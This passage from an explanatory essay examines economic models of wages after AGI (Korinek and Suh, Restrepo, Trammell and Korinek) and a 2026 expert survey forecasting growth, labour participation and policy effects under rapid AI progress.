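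A society could also keep some work human by choice. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They also work out what a government would do if it cared only about wage growth. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would leave automation alone for 14 years and then slow it down, after which wages would grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The country would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost all of the output it could have had. Workers would presumably be better off if the government let the economy grow much richer, taxed it and shared out the money, provided the government could be relied on to do so.

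The 64 percent fall in wages is much less certain than its precision suggests. Trammell and Korinek point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023) that today's data can't show what a worker's labor will be worth once machines can do everything. Different sets of productivity terms fit the current economy equally well but give different wages after full automation. The conclusion that wages would stop rising with output is more robust than any figure for how far they would fall.

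### Paid by the cost of a replacement

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council, concludes that average wages are higher after AGI than before it. He assumes that AI can do each kind of work with a finite amount of compute, even work that seems to need a human touch, and that the stock of compute grows without limit. An AI therapist that is always available and never tires might use an enormous amount of compute, but he doubts that many people would insist on a human one.

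He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or growing food, is essential to continued growth. If the amount of it stayed fixed while the rest of the economy grew, its price would rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth or becoming ever more expensive. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics. Machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

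Either way, compute determines what people earn. A worker who competes with AI receives

$$\text{wage} = \text{value of a unit of compute} \times \text{units of compute needed to replace her}$$

and a worker in a job that AI has left alone gets less than this, because if she cost more, a firm would use compute. Say that it takes two units of compute to replace a bookkeeper and that a unit earns $10 an hour. She earns $20 an hour. If the economy later has a thousand times as much compute, output is far larger but she still earns $20. Wages stay above zero, they stop growing with the economy, and the labour share tends to zero.

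Restrepo disagrees with Korinek and Suh about which work people keep. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, people keep the tasks that machines cannot do, those tasks limit how much the economy can produce, and people's pay rises with output. In Restrepo's model, people keep only the work that isn't worth using compute for. A hotel harpist has a secure job in both cases, but her wage grows with the economy only if no amount of compute can produce what her audience is paying for. Trammell and Korinek don't think theory can settle what such work will be worth. They note that spending on horses and sailing boats has not approached zero, long after engines replaced them as transport.

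The labour share tends to zero in the long run, but this result doesn't include a timescale. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second and that the world's computers can together perform about $10^{21}$. On those figures, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all the computers. Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has been doubling about every ten months. At that pace, computers would match the brains' total computing power, and the labour share would fall to a half, after roughly 14 to 19 years. This is a rough estimate, because replacing an accountant may take far less compute than imitating an accountant's brain. Still, it means an economy could have AGI for years while most income went to workers.

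Restrepo uses a thought experiment to argue that average wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would make as much per head as they used to. If that were more than they earn in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible in an economy that already uses its resources as well as it can.

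The argument is valid, but its "old level" is unusual. Restrepo's economy before AGI has no computing power or other capital, so people produce with labor alone. Korinek and Suh's workers start with 4.6 units of capital each. After full automation, a unit of capital can earn 0.50 on its own, up from 0.16, so re-creating the old workplace would mean paying 2.3 per worker to rent the machines. The workplace would produce only 2.1 per worker, so the zone would go bankrupt.

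The two models give the same result here. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers earn 0.5 after full automation. That is the same as they would earn if machines could do nothing, but much less than they would earn if machines did only part of the work. Most readers of a wage forecast want to know about the second comparison.

Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. He adds that wages and the income from those resources, combined, would still rise. That helps a worker who also owns some land or machinery, provided her property stays secure, but it does not protect one who has only her labour to sell.

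How wages reach their final level depends on whether hardware or know-how is scarce. If AI developers know how to automate a job but hardware is scarce, firms automate it when that becomes worthwhile, and each worker's pay changes gradually. If hardware is plentiful but know-how is missing, AI takes over a job as soon as someone works out how to automate it. People whose tasks can't yet be automated then earn a large premium, which they lose all at once when the last of those tasks is automated. The rise in pay for electricians and cooks in Anthropic's extreme scenario looks like this kind of premium.

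### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

Many economists' standard reply to fears about AGI is the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two parties gain by trading even if one is better at everything, as long as each specializes in the work that requires it to give up the least. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, High Paying Jobs in the Age of AI*. One of his examples is an investor who is better than his secretary at every part of her job but still employs her, because his time is limited and doing her work would leave him less of it for investing.

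Suppose a lawyer bills $300 an hour and types twice as fast as her secretary. An hour of the secretary's typing saves the lawyer half an hour, which is worth $150. If the secretary earns $30 for that hour, both are better off than if the lawyer did her own typing.

Now suppose that anyone can run a copy of the lawyer for $10 an hour. The copy does an hour of the secretary's typing in half an hour, for $5. The secretary still has a comparative advantage in typing, and it still pays to employ her at some wage, but that wage is now at most $5 an hour. Epoch AI, a research institute, made this objection in a 2025 essay, arguing that comparative advantage shows that both sides benefit from trade but not whether the human side earns enough to eat. The forum post *Why I'm worried about job loss* adds that the principle doesn't predict how many jobs there will be either. *I Don't See How Comparative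 Advantage Applies*, a direct reply to Smith, argues that the model's simplifying assumptions break down this far from the situations it was built for.

Smith answers that running copies costs money, because compute is limited. If there is too little compute for all the profitable uses, customers will bid up the price of running a copy until it approaches $300 an hour, and the secretary's hour is worth $150 again. This argument is correct and uses the same equation as Restrepo's, but the result depends on compute staying that scarce. In Restrepo's model, the value of a unit of compute falls as the stock grows, until it settles at a constant level, and the pay of anyone who competes with AI falls with it. Smith has since said that people read too much into his essay. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible,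 not guaranteed.

Restrepo also points out that, contrary to a common belief, comparative advantage doesn't require AI to leave some essential work to people. In the textbook case of two countries trading two goods, a large enough country makes both and sets their relative price. AI is like a very large country in this example because it can be copied.

People might stay competitive with AI for longer in teams than as individuals. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, agree that copying removes the premium people earn for scarce expertise. But people have different strengths, whereas copies of a model all share the same weaknesses. In their example, a coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each score 1.8 for overall competence. A team with equal numbers of each scores 5, and a coder's wage rises from 1.49 to 4.13 although she is no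 better at coding. Such a team can outperform an AI that is much more competent than the average person. Presumably this protection lasts only while the best people are still better than AI at something the team needs, so it applies more to the approach to AGI than to its arrival.

### How land changes the answer

In the models so far, a person who is interchangeable with a machine earns a constant wage, because each extra machine is as useful as the last, however many there are. This assumes that firms can expand every input to production. Epoch AI's essay covers the case where they can't. AGI amounts to a vast increase in the supply of labour, and when some other input stays fixed, each additional worker adds less to output than the last.

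The simplest example treats AI workers and people as the same input, so $L$ now counts both. Without land, output is $Y = A\,L^{0.6}K^{0.4}$. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is $0.6\,A\,(K/L)^{0.4}$. If labour and capital both grow 100-fold, $K/L$ stays the same, so the wage rises only if $A$ does.

With land, let output be $Y = A\,L^{0.57}K^{0.38}W^{0.05}$, where $W$ is a fixed amount of land that earns 5 percent of income. Trammell and Korinek put the actual share of natural resources slightly below that. If labour and capital both multiply by $N$ while productivity multiplies by $g$, the wage changes by the factor

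$$g \times N^{-0.05}$$

The table shows the results when productivity rises by 20 percent and the wage starts at 100.

| Labour and capital multiply by | Wage without land | Wage with land | Output with land multiplies by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 107 | 11 |
| 100 | 120 | 95 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 120 | 76 | 7,600 |

The same AI and technical progress raise wages by 20 percent in a model without land. Adding land turns that gain into a loss once labour and capital have grown about 38-fold. In the middle row, the country is 95 times as rich and landowners' income has also risen 95-fold, but a worker earns 5 percent less than before. In a speculative illustration from Epoch AI's essay, AI workers become so numerous that their hardware pushes up the price of land, making food expensive to grow. A wage that had barely fallen on average could then buy much less food.

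In farming societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages up again. AI workers remove that floor because they keep working as long as they earn their running costs, which could be well below the cost of feeding a person. Epoch AI's essay puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, public payments or charity.

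The example also allows a check on those odds. To cut wages to a tenth through land alone, with no technical progress, labour and capital would have to multiply by $10^{20}$, which nobody expects by 2045. A shortage of ordinary capital lowers wages far faster. In the version without land, wages also fall to a tenth if AI workers multiply the labour force by 316 and the stock of factories, roads and machines doesn't grow at all. Epoch AI describes this possibility, noting that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling America's railways would be a monumental task. The one-in-three chance must therefore rest mainly on builders failing to keep up, even with AGI to help them and extraordinary returns for investors on anything they build.

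For the longer run, the essay argues that technical progress has to end. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about $10^{129}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to expect progress to stop eventually, but a weak reason to expect it to stop within a century, as the two-in-three figure requires.

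Trammell and Korinek also doubt that natural resources will severely limit output in the foreseeable future, because people use energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. If land becomes hard to do without, though, its share of income would rise above 5 percent and wages would fall sooner than in the table. Korinek and Suh simulate a fixed input with a 10 percent share. Even in their business-as-usual scenario, wages then peak after about 10 years, and after 25 a worker is worth no more than a machine. The simulation has no technical progress apart from automation, so it probably exaggerates how soon this would happen.

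Wages fall because investors keep building machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, without a fixed input, a machine earns 0.5 no matter how many there are. With a fixed input, each new machine earns a little less, and investors keep building until the return is just enough to cover wear and compensate them for waiting to spend their money. With the same parameter values, that return is 0.14, so a worker who is interchangeable with a machine also earns 0.14.

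In their survey, revised in September 2025, Trammell and Korinek sort the long-run results by the two assumptions. They suppose that once machines can replace people, inventors focus on improving the machines.

| | Everything can expand | Land or another input is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| People differ at least slightly from machines | Wages rise faster and faster | Wages may rise or fall |
| People and machines are interchangeable | Wages stagnate | Wages fall towards zero |

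They compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same mix of skills as local workers, wages return to their old level once the country has built enough extra workplaces. If their skills differ, some local workers lose, but local workers as a group gain from trading with them. If land is limited, a larger population can make everyone's labour worth less. In the left-hand column, wages grow explosively under "slightly different" but don't grow under "the same", and no one can measure a difference that small using labour market data from before AGI.

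### Automated research and the path of wages

These examples used a 20 percent rise in productivity for simplicity, but AI that does research could raise productivity much further. Today, a richer country can buy more laboratories, but it can't quickly produce more scientists, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If machines can do research, the country can spend its extra output on more machine researchers, which raise output again.

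Trammell and Korinek find that automating research raises long-run growth only modestly as long as production still needs people. On a common estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, long-run productivity growth is a third of population growth with human researchers and half of it with automated ones. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises annual productivity growth from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. Growth could still surge temporarily before settling at that rate. They calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. If machines take over production as well, growth in the model speeds up without limit for almost any estimate of how hard ideas are to find.

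Partial automation may be enough for explosive growth. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops: discoveries in one field of research help the others, and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields produces a singularity within six years. In these models, a singularity means that output grows toward infinity as a fixed date approaches. No real economy can do that, so the result is best read as a sign that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

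Restrepo's model also has AI doing all the research, and growth in it is fast but steady. He takes the growth of compute as given, so a richer economy doesn't build chips any faster, and the model lacks the feedback loop that drives Davidson and colleagues' result. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the assumption in standard models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so the ten-millionth virtual researcher may add very little. The article still predicts that automated research will cause a technological explosion, but argues that the usual evidence for one is weaker than it looks.

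Better technology can reverse the collapse in wages. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker who is interchangeable with a machine earns $A$, the level of productivity, and research raises $A$. Productivity has to multiply by 2.8 to bring the wage from 0.5 back to its original 1.40, which takes 52 years at 2 percent annual growth and 11 years at 10 percent. With a growth explosion, wages recover sooner and then rise without limit, even as the labour share keeps falling. A worker's lifetime earnings would then depend on the time between AI becoming able to do her job and AI research taking off, and a forecast of long-run wages includes neither date.

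The recovery also depends on what the new technology improves. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with one sector run entirely by robots and another in which people work with equipment. When robots get better, investors move their money out of equipment and into robots. A builder whose employer sells the crane to buy robots then produces less. If equipment earns 40 percent of the income in the human sector, productivity there has to grow at least two-thirds as fast as the robots' efficiency to keep wages from falling. Korinek and Suh avoid the problem by assuming that research raises the productivity of people and machines equally. They expect fixed inputs to eventually slow both production and research, but they do not model research and fixed inputs together. Trammell and Korinek's survey does, but it reports only growth rates for those cases and leaves the wage column blank.

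## What do experts forecast when they are told to assume rapid AI progress?

Models of wages after AGI show what would follow from full automation, but not how likely it is or how long it would take to show up in the national accounts. One way to estimate these is to ask people who study the subject. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave unconditional forecasts, which covered everything they thought might happen, and forecasts that assumed AI would advance rapidly by 2030.

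### Who answered

The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3 percent) finished the survey. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists and 52 AI experts, roughly half from AI companies and half from think tanks. Thirty-eight superforecasters and 401 members of the public also took part. The survey took eight hours on average, experts earned $100 an hour, and respondents wrote out their reasons, so the answers are more considered than those in most polls.

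A public summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, calls the economists "leading". That description is generous, because only two came from the pool of well-known economists and 63 percent had never published in a top-five economics journal. They were also younger and more often European than the economists invited. Karger and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American respondents. They describe the effect as minimal, but it lowered two of the study's headline numbers. The median growth forecast for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 4.0 to 3.5 percent, and the participation forecast fell from 58 to 55 percent. Weighting also can't correct for whatever made 3 percent of the experts accept the invitation and the rest decline.

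### Three versions of 2030

The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional at the end of 2030, but not how much people use it.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, it can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can work in any home or factory.

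Respondents gave the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for 2030. The averages were:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

AI experts and economists barely differ. The probabilities may already be out of date. In a separate expert panel that answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The panel and the main survey included different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The economic forecasts from the two surveys were much the same.

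### What the economists expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so the typical respondent saw about a one-in-ten chance of a result below the range and the same chance of one above it. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date shown.

| | Recent value | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid |
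|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 2.5% (0.4–5.0) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| Participation rate | 62.6% | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 58.3% (50.0–65.0) | 55.0% (45.5–61.0) |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% (69.0–78.0) | 75.0% (69.8–80.4) | 75.0% (69.0–80.2) | 80.0% (69.9–85.2) |

The median forecasts for growth and wealth concentration under rapid progress have precedents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent in 1992–2001, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939. Labour force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, before most women had paid jobs. But at the lower end of the forecast range for participation, 45.5 percent, tens of millions of people would have left the labour force.

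Economists' forecasts of growth close to its trend are consistent with their view that substantial AI progress is likely. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate and 3.3 percent in the rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities the economists assign to each scenario gives 2.5 percent, which equals their overall forecast, although medians need not average out this way. An economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise her forecast by only 0.8 percentage points.

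Karger and colleagues attribute to AI roughly half of the fall in labor force participation forecast under rapid progress, which they equate to 10 million lost jobs by 2050. They compare the participation rate forecast under rapid progress, 55.0 percent, with the 59.2 percent forecast under slow progress. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people in a population of 270 million adults, which they round down. The total would include people who left work by choice, such as a programmer who retired at 50 on her AI shares, as well as those who gave up looking for a job.

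The economists' unemployment forecasts look far milder than Anthropic's. Under rapid progress, economists expect 6 percent unemployment in 2030, one point more than under slow progress, whereas AI adds 8 points in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Part of the gap arises because everyone without work keeps looking for it in Anthropic's model, while the economists expect many to stop. Together, the economists' participation and unemployment forecasts imply that rapid progress lowers the share of adults with a job by 2.7 points compared with slow progress. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the share falls by about 5 points if participation would otherwise have stayed at its 2025 level. The employment effects therefore differ by about a factor of two, compared with a factor of eight for unemployment.

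### What the experts disagree about

Tom Cunningham compared published forecasts in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters mostly accept the same economic reasoning but differ over how capable AI will become. He is at least partly right, because Acemoglu's small productivity estimate and the explosive growth in Trammell and Korinek's survey come from compatible theories that assume very different AI capabilities.

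Karger and colleagues tested the idea and reached the opposite conclusion. They pooled the economists' forecasts into one distribution and split its variance, a measure of how spread out the forecasts are, into parts. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $R$ whether progress is rapid, and $I$ an economist picked at random. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid R, I)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R, I] \mid R)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid R])$$

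The first term is each economist's uncertainty about the outcome once she knows whether progress is rapid. The second is disagreement between economists about the effects of a given level of progress. The third is the spread that comes from not knowing which level of progress will occur, part of which reflects disagreement about how likely each level is.

| | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
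| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Not knowing which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| – of which disagreement about the odds | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore matters about fifty times as much for forecasts of growth in 2030 as disagreement about whether rapid progress will arrive. The economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts is larger than either disagreement, so a finance ministry would not narrow the range much by consulting more economists.

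The tiny figure for disagreement about the odds is partly a result of the economists' modest expectations. That component equals

$$(\mu_R - \mu_S)^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_S$ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without rapid progress, and $p_i$ is economist $i$'s probability of rapid progress. The published shares imply that the two averages are only about one percentage point apart. If rapid progress hardly changes growth, then it hardly matters who is right about its chances. Had the group expected it to add ten points, the same disagreement about the odds would count a hundred times as much and outweigh the disagreement about effects.

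Cunningham can therefore be right about the public debate, which includes people in the industry who expect AI to transform growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about their 69 economists. They acknowledge that their sample may leave out the most extreme beliefs about progress. They also combined the slow and moderate scenarios for this calculation, so any disagreement over which of those two is more likely counts as disagreement about AI's effects. That probably matters little for growth, since the median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. A more serious problem is that two economists who both assume "rapid" progress may imagine AI with different abilities. The written reasons suggest that those who departed from the scenario's description usually imagined slower progress in robotics and faster progress in mental work.

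### Why only 3.5 percent?

Economists most often gave slow diffusion as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because businesses had to reorganise around them. Others mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, climate change or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

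The economists' 2030 forecast is compatible with taking the rapid-progress scenario seriously. It covers growth from 2025 to 2029, but the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of the growth would come before the technology. Their answers on adoption are also coherent. Under rapid progress, they expect generative AI to assist 24 percent of working hours in 2030, and productivity to grow about one percentage point a year faster than it does now. In the productivity formula from Anthropic's model, these figures imply a saving of roughly 30 percent on the work AI assists, about what Korinek and colleagues assume for the AI of mid-2026. The economists seem to have pictured many more people using tools like today's, which is a reasonable guess for those years.

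The objection is much stronger for 2050. By then, businesses would have had almost 20 years to adopt machines that are as cheap as people and better at most tasks, yet the growth forecast is only 0.2 points higher than for 2030. A defender of the forecasts could reply that a new technology raises output once and growth then returns to normal. The survey didn't ask about growth between 2030 and 2044, so forecasters could have expected a boom in those years.

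The forecasts of household income make that unlikely, at least for ordinary families. Under rapid progress, economists expect the median household to earn $100,000 in 2050, up from $80,610 in 2023 after inflation, a gain of 0.8 percent a year. That is low even compared with their own growth forecasts. If growth rises steadily from 3.3 to 3.5 percent, the economy will be 2.3 times as large in 2050 as in 2025. Even if labour's share falls from 55 to 45 percent, as they expect, total pay would rise by nearly 90 percent, while the median household's income would rise by 24 percent. A larger population and more unequal pay would explain some of the gap, but it seems more likely that respondents answered each question separately by extending the trend on the chart they were shown. Karger and colleagues concede that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have anchored the answers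 too strongly.

The forecasts for different kinds of work raise the same suspicion. Business and analytical industries are forecast to keep 20 to 21 percent of the labour force under rapid progress, even though AI in that scenario outperforms every bookkeeper and paralegal. Economists ranked occupations in nearly the same order whether or not they assumed rapid progress, and their predictions were unrelated to a standard measure of each occupation's exposure to language models.

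The AI experts did not forecast explosive growth either. Assuming rapid progress, their median forecast for 2050 is 5.3 percent growth, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 9.3 percent. They are familiar with the technology, but they looked at the same charts as the economists. I would not read the economists' 3.5 percent as a measurement of what such machines would do.

The 2050 figure is better read as the view of people who doubt that any technology can move a rich economy far from its trend.

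### Asking for the inputs instead

Korinek and colleagues tried a different method in August 2026. They asked 10,980 US adults which of eight tasks AI would be able to do as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents also estimated how much people would use AI, how much time it saves, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation. The survey did not ask about growth or unemployment. Instead, the economists converted each person's answers into inputs for their model and used it to calculate the outcomes.

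| Input for 2030 | Median answer | Middle half of answers | Substantial scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 44% | 20–59% | 30% |
| Share of those tasks' instances done with AI | 40% | 22–61% | 40% |
| Share of AI's work that it does alone | 47% | 25–65% | 75% |
| Gain per instance, in logs | 0.44 | 0.09–1.02 | 0.45 |
| Months to find a job in a new occupation | 8 | 5–20 | 6 |

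The median results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, growth of 5.3 percent in the final year, and unemployment of 4.6 percent. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranges from 3 to 19 percent.

When asked directly, the public in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast average annual growth of 2.4 percent for 2025 to 2029. The Anthropic result is about 3.6 percent on the same basis. Americans' expected growth therefore appears to be about a percentage point higher each year when a model calculates it from their beliefs about AI. Perhaps people don't work out what those beliefs imply. The model also leaves out recessions and other drags on growth that people might consider when they forecast.

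Converting answers into inputs may exaggerate the difference. Someone who expects AI to master all eight tasks is counted as expecting it to handle 95 percent of knowledge work. When knowledge workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was that by 2030 AI would be able to do tasks that take up 27 percent of their hours. The same group's answers about the eight tasks converted to 71 percent. Using the lower figure would cut the productivity gain by about three fifths, which would put the public between the modest and substantial scenarios.

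The calculated outcomes also rest on only 3,259 people, because about half of the sample answered for 2027 instead of 2030, and Korinek and colleagues dropped anyone who was unsure about any of the five inputs. They set the remaining inputs, such as how fast capital expands, to their substantial-scenario values, which pulls the results towards that scenario. Some respondents were also mistaken about the present, with 19 percent saying that AI would never write routine business emails as well as a professional. Still, the method lets researchers spot such mistakes now, whereas they would have to wait until 2050 to check a growth forecast for that year.

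### What policy could change

Karger and colleagues also asked how six policies would affect economic growth and labour force participation by 2030. Economists most favoured retraining, which would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for courses. They predicted that under rapid progress it would raise participation by 1 percentage point and growth by 0.2 points. Their participation forecast for 2030 is 2.2 points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress, so retraining would offset nearly half of the difference. That seems optimistic if AI can do most of the jobs people might retrain for, and several economists said that automation could outpace such programmes.

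The economists expected a universal basic income of $1,000 a month to reduce labor force participation by 2 percentage points and leave growth unchanged. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation by 1 to 2 points, the most of any policy, but only 13.7 percent of economists supported it, compared with 57.1 percent of the public. They expected more generous unemployment insurance to change neither growth nor participation, but 62.3 percent of economists supported it.

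People judging these policies care about other things more than growth and participation. Unemployment insurance, for example, exists to protect a family's income after a layoff, but the survey didn't ask how much any policy would do that. An official choosing between these policies could learn from the survey which ones economists prefer, but not how much better off a laid-off clerk would be under each.

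### What respondents were to do about catastrophe

Respondents who thought a question would become invalid, for instance because human economic activity had ceased, were told to enter –100 percent for growth, 0 percent for participation and the wealth share, and $0 for household income at the percentile concerned. Some questions gave human extinction as the example. Respondents were not told to assume that humanity survives, so the forecasts formally include futures in which it does not.

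At least one superforecaster applied the rule, entering –100 percent as the 10th percentile for growth in 2050. This forecaster cited a 40 percent chance of extinction if AGI is developed and a better-than-even chance of AGI by then. An economist who worried that AI might destroy most of civilisation wrote that this would reduce growth to zero. But zero growth means that output stays the same, so the economist either misread the scale or had not thought the case through.

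The rule works badly for unemployment, where it also required an entry of 0 percent, so a forecaster who feared extinction would have had to record it as full employment. The instructions don't cover a future in which people lose control of AI but stay alive and keep working. Because the study reports medians and percentiles, the typical economist's numbers would look almost the same whether she put the risk of extinction at zero or at 5 percent.

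## Should forecasts be conditional on how the transition unfolds?

Karger and colleagues asked for each figure both with and without an assumption about AI progress. Most forecasters publish only one of the two, and many don't say which. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked a panel of economists whether AI would add or remove jobs overall, five predicted a loss, eight no change and two a gain. One of the five, Chandar, later explained in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* that he had been thinking about labour force participation some 50 years ahead. He expected it to fall mainly because people would be rich enough not to need a job. A newspaper reader who saw five predictions of job losses would probably have pictured layoffs instead. Chandar had also held everything else fixed, including government policy and whether AI stays aligned with human interests, though he sees no chance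 that everything else will stay fixed. He called his forecast "an instructive device" and would hesitate to bet much on it.

### The case for stating the condition

The argument for conditional forecasts starts with how widely the predicted outcomes differ. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares Acemoglu's productivity gain of under 1 percent over ten years with Korinek's scenarios, in which GDP grows by up to 18 percent a year. The two figures measure different things and assume very different AI, so averaging them would produce a forecast for a world that neither economist has described.

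A median forecast can also obscure the outcome that matters most. Suppose there are seven equally likely futures. In six of them, AI spreads gradually and unemployment in 2030 is 4.0, 4.2, 4.4, 4.6, 4.8 or 5.0 percent. In the seventh, an upheaval raises unemployment to 12 percent. The median, or middle value, is 4.6 percent. It would still be 4.6 percent if the upheaval raised unemployment to 40 percent, and it would be 4.5 percent if the seventh future were left out. A forecaster who sees a one-in-seven chance of upheaval would therefore publish almost the same median as one who sees no chance of it.

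The upheaval does raise the mean, from 4.5 to 5.6 percent, but unemployment isn't 5.6 percent in any of the seven futures. An insurance fund sized for that rate would be too large in six of them and less than half the necessary size in the other.

In Karger and colleagues' survey, economists' median forecast for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress is 55 percent, which looks like an orderly decline. But when they pooled the economists' full ranges, the combined forecast gave about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent.

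A forecaster could reveal such risks by publishing an unconditional range for unemployment, but readers still wouldn't know how the rest of the economy is doing when unemployment is high. After the 2008 financial crisis, US output fell sharply and unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent while output grows by 15 percent a year. A treasury is short of revenue in the first case, but in the second it has plenty of income to tax, most of it from capital.

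Readers also disagree about the odds. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. If a forecaster publishes the two branches separately, readers can apply their own odds. In the example, someone who thinks the chance of upheaval is one in three would expect average unemployment of 7 percent, and someone who thinks it is one in twenty would expect 4.9. Neither could work this out from the 5.6 percent alone, because a small chance of upheaval and a slightly worse outlook in every scenario could produce the same average.

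This assumes that the condition makes a large difference. In the example, whether the upheaval happens accounts for almost 99 percent of the variance in unemployment. In the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, uncertainty about the speed of AI progress accounted for about 5 percent of the variance. If those economists are right, splitting a growth forecast by AI progress is hardly worthwhile, and forecasters should look for a condition that matters more.

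*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), a paper on whether AI erodes shared knowledge, claims that another advantage of a conditional forecast is that it "cannot be honestly reduced to a slogan". But the headline that turned Anthropic's scenarios into a prediction suggests that this protection is weak.

### Causes and results

A forecaster could condition on what AI can do, how widely people use it, who owns it, what governments do about it, or whether people stay in control of it. The best conditions are causes from outside the economy, because anything the economy causes is part of what the forecaster is trying to predict, but all five of these depend at least partly on the economy.

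| Condition | Cause or result? | How the economy affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Mostly an outside cause over a few years | Profits and investors pay for the next models |
| Diffusion | Mostly a result | Firms adopt AI where it costs less than workers |
| Ownership | A given today, a result by 2050 | Saving and share prices change who owns what |
| Policy | Partly each | Voters who lose their jobs demand action |
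| Human control | Mostly an outside cause | Competition may leave less time for safety work |

Karger and colleagues conditioned only on AI's capability. They reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into a business could all delay its use, so respondents still had to forecast its diffusion. Anthropic's economists conditioned on both capability and diffusion. Since Korinek and colleagues always multiply the two together, the share of the economy's work that AI does could replace them as a single condition.

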